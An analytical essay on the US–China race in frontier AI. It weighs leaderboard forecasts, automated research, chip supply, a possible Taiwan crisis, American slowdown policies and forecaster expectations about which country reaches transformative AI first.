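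One release can also change a forecast. In the spring, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI saw the American lead widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding fairly steady. After Kimi K3 came out in July, scaling01's trend lines for Chinese and American models on the same index crossed.

Later releases are evidence against that crossing. The best Chinese model was no closer to the top of the Artificial Analysis index in October than in July, and by late November it was much further behind, partly because the tests had changed. scaling01 also projected that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027, which now looks very unlikely. The State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had placed a Chinese lab about one release cycle from the top of a major leaderboard. It said a win should cover broad ability and survive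 routine updates to the rankings, and no Chinese model had achieved such a win by late November.

### When will China match Mythos Preview?

scaling01 also predicted that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview by 7 March 2027, a forward-looking gap of 11 months with a range of about nine to 14. Lines for single labs gave earlier dates, 23 December 2026 for Moonshot and 31 December for Z.ai.

Epoch had no score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 assumed 161. No Chinese model had reached that by 1 September, when K3 stood at 157.3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 155.2. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro may have come close in October. On a separate index from Artificial Analysis, it matched an American model about three months older, and the American flagships from July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, score 161.1 and 161.6 on the ECI. If K3.1 Pro did come close, Moonshot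 was months ahead of the forecast.

The target has probably risen, though. scaling01 put Mythos Preview one point above Claude Fable 5, which then scored 160. Epoch's September data put Fable 5 at 162.5, so Mythos Preview would presumably score higher now too. A model could also match its overall score without matching the hacking ability that made it famous. Moonshot says it deliberately restricted that ability in K3.1 Pro.

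Under these forecasts, a Chinese model could therefore match the American models of early 2026 on schedule or sooner while American developers stay ahead. The forecasts don't show whether the trends will continue, and several things could disrupt those trends.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI can do much of the work of improving AI, progress could accelerate, because a better model would do better research and so produce the next improvement sooner. Whether this would widen the leader's advantage depends on how one measures that advantage.

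Suppose that American models take a year to go from 100 to 110 on the invented scale, six months to reach 120 and three more to reach 130, because each model speeds up work on the next. Chinese models follow exactly the same path seven months later:

| American score | Chinese score at that time | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 104 | 6 points | 7 months |
| 120 | 109 | 11 points | 7 months |
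| 130 | 113 | 17 points | 7 months |

The gap in ability nearly triples, but the lag in months doesn't change. If each country's rate of progress depends only on how good its own models are, the follower reaches every level the same number of months after the leader. The lag grows only if American labs improve faster than Chinese labs do at the same level of ability.

The American lead might last because AI systems that do research run on chips, so a lab with more computing power can run more of them and test more of their ideas. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in computing to compound into better methods and then a lasting lead. It cites an analysis that Huawei would make 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Lin Junyang, also known as Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's work on Qwen, discussed Alibaba's shortage of computing power at a conference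 in Beijing in January 2026. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he says that OpenAI and others put huge amounts of computing into next-generation research, while serving customers uses up most of what Alibaba has.

There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models are speeding up their research. scaling01 estimates that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every four months. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies took the prospect of automated AI research seriously enough to call in July for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" it through international coordination.

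A self-sustaining loop should also make progress accelerate, and Epoch's data to 1 September don't show that. The frontier has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024. Fable 5, released in June, scored half a point above that line, and no American model released in the next twelve weeks beat it. The last clear acceleration came with reasoning models. The companies may have had better models that they hadn't released, and a loop that started in the summer would barely show yet. Still, the data for 2026 fit much better with AI helping researchers than with AI having replaced them.

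Chinese labs might also benefit from automated research. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is useful in almost every experiment. Chinese labs can also use American models as research assistants, as Alibaba allegedly did with Claude. But scaling01 had seen no scientific breakthroughs from Chinese models by July, and so doubted that they were as good as American ones. If automated research takes off, the American advantage in computing will probably lengthen China's lag, and will lengthen it more if American companies keep their best research models to themselves.

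### A plateau

American progress could also stall. If it had stopped on 1 September, Chinese models would have needed to gain 5.2 points to catch up, which would take four to six months at the two Chinese rates calculated above. Catching up would take longer in practice because copying helps less as the gap closes.

Even if China drew level during a plateau, the country with more chips and researchers would have a better chance of finding whatever ended it, and so of reaching transformative AI first. A long plateau would help China mainly by giving it time to build more chips. A plateau caused by a collapse in investment might not help China at all, because Chinese companies also depend on investors. Bloomberg Intelligence expects the Chinese AI industry to stay unprofitable until perhaps 2030.

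### A new method

A new kind of AI could make experience with language models less valuable. Recorded Future (2025) thought algorithmic breakthroughs could shift the balance towards either country before 2030. Some important ideas have been cheap to discover, so a Chinese lab could find the next one.

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now at Tencent, is not confident that one will. He told the Beijing conference that many talented people in China will take up and improve an idea once somebody has proved it works, but that too few want to work on problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether success is possible. Lin agreed that Americans take more risks, but thought a shortage of chips had some advantages, since it forces a lab to design its methods and hardware to work well together. He suggested that Chinese companies might one day design a model and a chip together.

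American labs would also have to go without the breakthrough long enough for it to matter, which is unlikely if the lab that makes it publishes it. A method tied to a Chinese chip, like the one Lin imagines, would be harder to copy, and so would one that needed little computing. But nothing in the recent history of AI suggests that more computing would stop being useful.

### Stolen weights and a crisis over Taiwan

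How much a stolen American model would help China depends on when it was stolen. A model stolen in 2027 that was soon out of date would help for some months. Stealing the first transformative model would give China the same technology almost at once, though China could run fewer copies of it than the United States could.

A war over Taiwan would disrupt the American supply of chips, because TSMC makes most of them there. Forecasters consider such a war one of the main uncertainties. In February 2026, on a question about when the first general AI system will arrive, a war started by China had 83 votes as a key factor, compared with 14 for a collapse in funding, according to a copy of the question kept by Longterm Wiki.

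Such a war would probably not put China ahead quickly, because American data centres would keep the chips they already had. If Huawei kept producing 4 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output of computing power each year, it would take 25 years to match what Nvidia made in 2026 alone. China would also lose access to smuggled chips and, very likely, foreign memory. But if China managed to double its stock of computing power every year while the American stock stayed the same, the sixteenfold gap between the top labs would close in four years. A crisis in 2027 could therefore matter a lot for AI that arrives in the 2030s.

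War could also push Beijing to pool its chips. The AI Futures Project thinks China could catch up or take the lead if it pooled chips better than the United States did.

### If the United States slowed down

The American lead could also shrink if Americans choose to slow down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when a country develops AI above a given level of capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports pacing but writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, concluded from Kimi K3's success that the United States must not slow AI down with excessive regulation.

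Amodei treats the lead as a number of months that a slowdown would use up. This is roughly right for a complete stop, but the relevant number is the forward-looking gap, or how long China would need to reach the level at which American labs stopped. scaling01 estimated this gap at 11 months for Mythos Preview. Chinese labs might take longer without newer American models to learn from. A pause of a few weeks at one company would shorten the lead by a few weeks at most.

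A permanent slowdown has a different effect, because Chinese labs gain less from copying when American labs improve more slowly. In the earlier example, where Chinese models gain 6 points a year from their own research and the rest from copying, the gap settled at 8 points. If American labs slow from 10 points a year to 8, the gap settles at 4 points, or six months. China draws level only if American labs slow to 6 points a year. The result depends on how much Chinese labs gain from their own research. If that is 8 points a year, an American slowdown to 8 is enough to end the lead.

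ChinaTalk's essay on an American slowdown works through two versions of it.

The US government could restrict the computing power that American labs use, or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing than the last. At the growth rate implied by IFP's figures, losing half of their effective computing power would set American labs back by a little over three months. Losing three quarters would set them back six and a half months, nearly all of the measured seven-month lead.

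Unlike those one-off cuts, a limit on growth would keep shrinking the American lead every year. If the effective computing power of American labs grew sixfold a year while that of Chinese labs kept growing thirteenfold, a seven-month lead would fall to between three and four months after one year and disappear after two. In reality it would last somewhat longer, since Chinese labs would have less and less to copy. The effect of restricting automated research is the hardest to judge. If automation turns out to be the main source of American progress, giving it up could shrink the lead far more than these figures suggest, unless China gave it up too.

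Ordinary safety rules would matter much less. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the ones under discussion would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. Losing 2 percent of their computing power would set American labs back about three days.

**Delayed releases.** American labs could instead keep developing at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk gives the example of a six-month delay. If following American models saves Chinese labs about six months, and they then get each new model six months later, the balance between the two countries may hardly change. The true gap, counting unreleased models, might even grow.

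However, a public lag of seven months would shrink to one if Chinese labs kept up their pace. Leaderboards would show China almost level even though American companies had lost none of their private lead, and Washington could come under intense pressure to abandon the policy.

A delay also has drawbacks. Companies would lose revenue from models they couldn't sell, so they could buy fewer chips, though ChinaTalk doubts that much of that revenue would go to Chinese labs. The most valuable weights would also stay inside the companies for longer, and spies might steal them before anyone else had comparable models. If Chinese labs rely on American releases less than IFP thinks, a delay would do little to slow them down, though it wouldn't slow American development either.

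Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make pacing safe, and nobody had a clear answer. In practice, she says, the answer seems to be that larger is always better. Some proposals for enlarging the lead, such as pushing ahead with AI that improves itself, would also speed up what pacing is meant to control.

### Early arrival favours the leader

How much this matters depends on how much time is left before transformative AI. The next table assumes that China is seven months behind at the start of 2027 and shows where it would stand if an American company built transformative AI on each of three dates.

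| The lag from 2027 onwards | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2032 | Arrival in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 7 months behind | 7 months behind | 7 months behind |
| Grows by 2 months a year | 9 months behind | 17 months behind | 33 months behind |
| Shrinks by 2 months a year | 5 months behind | 3 months ahead | 19 months ahead |
| Grows by 2 months a year until 2030, then shrinks by 3 | 9 months behind | 7 months behind | 17 months ahead |

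All dates are the start of the year. "Ahead" means a Chinese company would have got there first. The size of a Chinese lead in 2040 shouldn't be taken literally, because American labs would by then be copying Chinese ones.

To draw level by 2028, China would have to close the seven-month American lead in one year. To draw level by 2032, it would have to gain only 1.4 months a year, and by 2040 about half a month a year. A slow but steady improvement would therefore be enough to erase the lead by 2040, even though it would leave most of it in place in 2028.

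The lag could plausibly shrink. AISI's measure of the lag in hacking fell by two to three months between 2025 and July 2026, and one technology executive told NDTV that soon "there won't be a gap at all". But AISI's measure covers only one skill and only open-weight models, and Epoch's broader measure has fluctuated without falling steadily. The lag could also plausibly grow. According to Tom's Hardware, it could reach nine months as the United States restricts chip rental and distillation, and DeepSeek is reportedly already struggling with the new protections against copying.

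The last row follows from what limits China. Chinese labs will probably remain short of chips and memory through 2030, and stricter American rules could worsen the shortage. After that, Chinese factories may produce enough of both, and China's advantages in electricity and talent could begin to help its labs more. Nobody knows whether this change would come in 2030, in 2036 or never. If it does come, China's chances of leading improve with each year that transformative AI is delayed.

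Estimates of when transformative AI will arrive have been moving earlier. Anthropic expects it by 2028. In February 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in April 2033. Later that year their estimate was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. General AI isn't the same as transformative AI, but the two dates probably move together. China would have almost no time to catch up at the early end of that range, but nearly ten years at the late end, when making up about three weeks a year would be enough.

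### Who do forecasters expect to be first?

Few forecasts are broken down by country. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) is broken down by company. In November 2025 its 61 forecasters gave Google's parent company, Alphabet, 34.6 percent, OpenAI 21.2 percent and Anthropic 18.2 percent. These three American companies total 74 percent, which leaves 26 percent for all other developers, including xAI, Meta and every Chinese developer.

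A small play-money market, *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, does compare countries, with the United States at 38 percent and China at 22. But only 24 people had traded on it, and the winning country will be the first whose economy grows at an annual rate above 30 percent, which is a measure of where AI's effects appear. Singapore is at 6 percent, presumably because a small economy can grow very fast using technology from elsewhere.

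The AI Futures Project expects the United States to win. In its scenario, China is three to six months behind even though it pools most of its computing power in one national project while American computing power stays divided among many companies. In Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, the United States leads by 12 to 24 months if Washington acts on chips and distillation. If it doesn't, the two countries are nearly level, with Chinese models a few months behind. Anthropic also warns in its introduction that China might overtake the United States, though this happens in neither scenario. Anthropic wants the policies that it says would produce the larger lead, so it may overstate the difference between the two scenarios.

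Some Chinese researchers doubt that China will take the lead soon. At the Beijing conference, Lin was asked how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders within three to five years, or by January 2031 at the latest. Liu, in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes his answer as "Below 20 percent", which Lin called very optimistic. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) describes the forecast more narrowly, as the chance of leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, said the gap might still be widening, because American companies keep most of their best models closed and China's open releases make its progress look better than it is.

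Both men had some reason to sound gloomy, since Chinese labs want more chips and more support, and they spoke before Kimi K3. But neither has an obvious interest in telling customers that American models will stay better.

Yao was much more hopeful. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he thinks China could repeat its success in electric cars and manufacturing, where its companies caught up quickly after others had led and then did better in some areas. To do so, he said, China would need to make its own advanced lithography machines and improve the software for its chips. Its AI companies would need business customers willing to pay, at home or abroad, and more of its researchers would have to take on unsolved problems.
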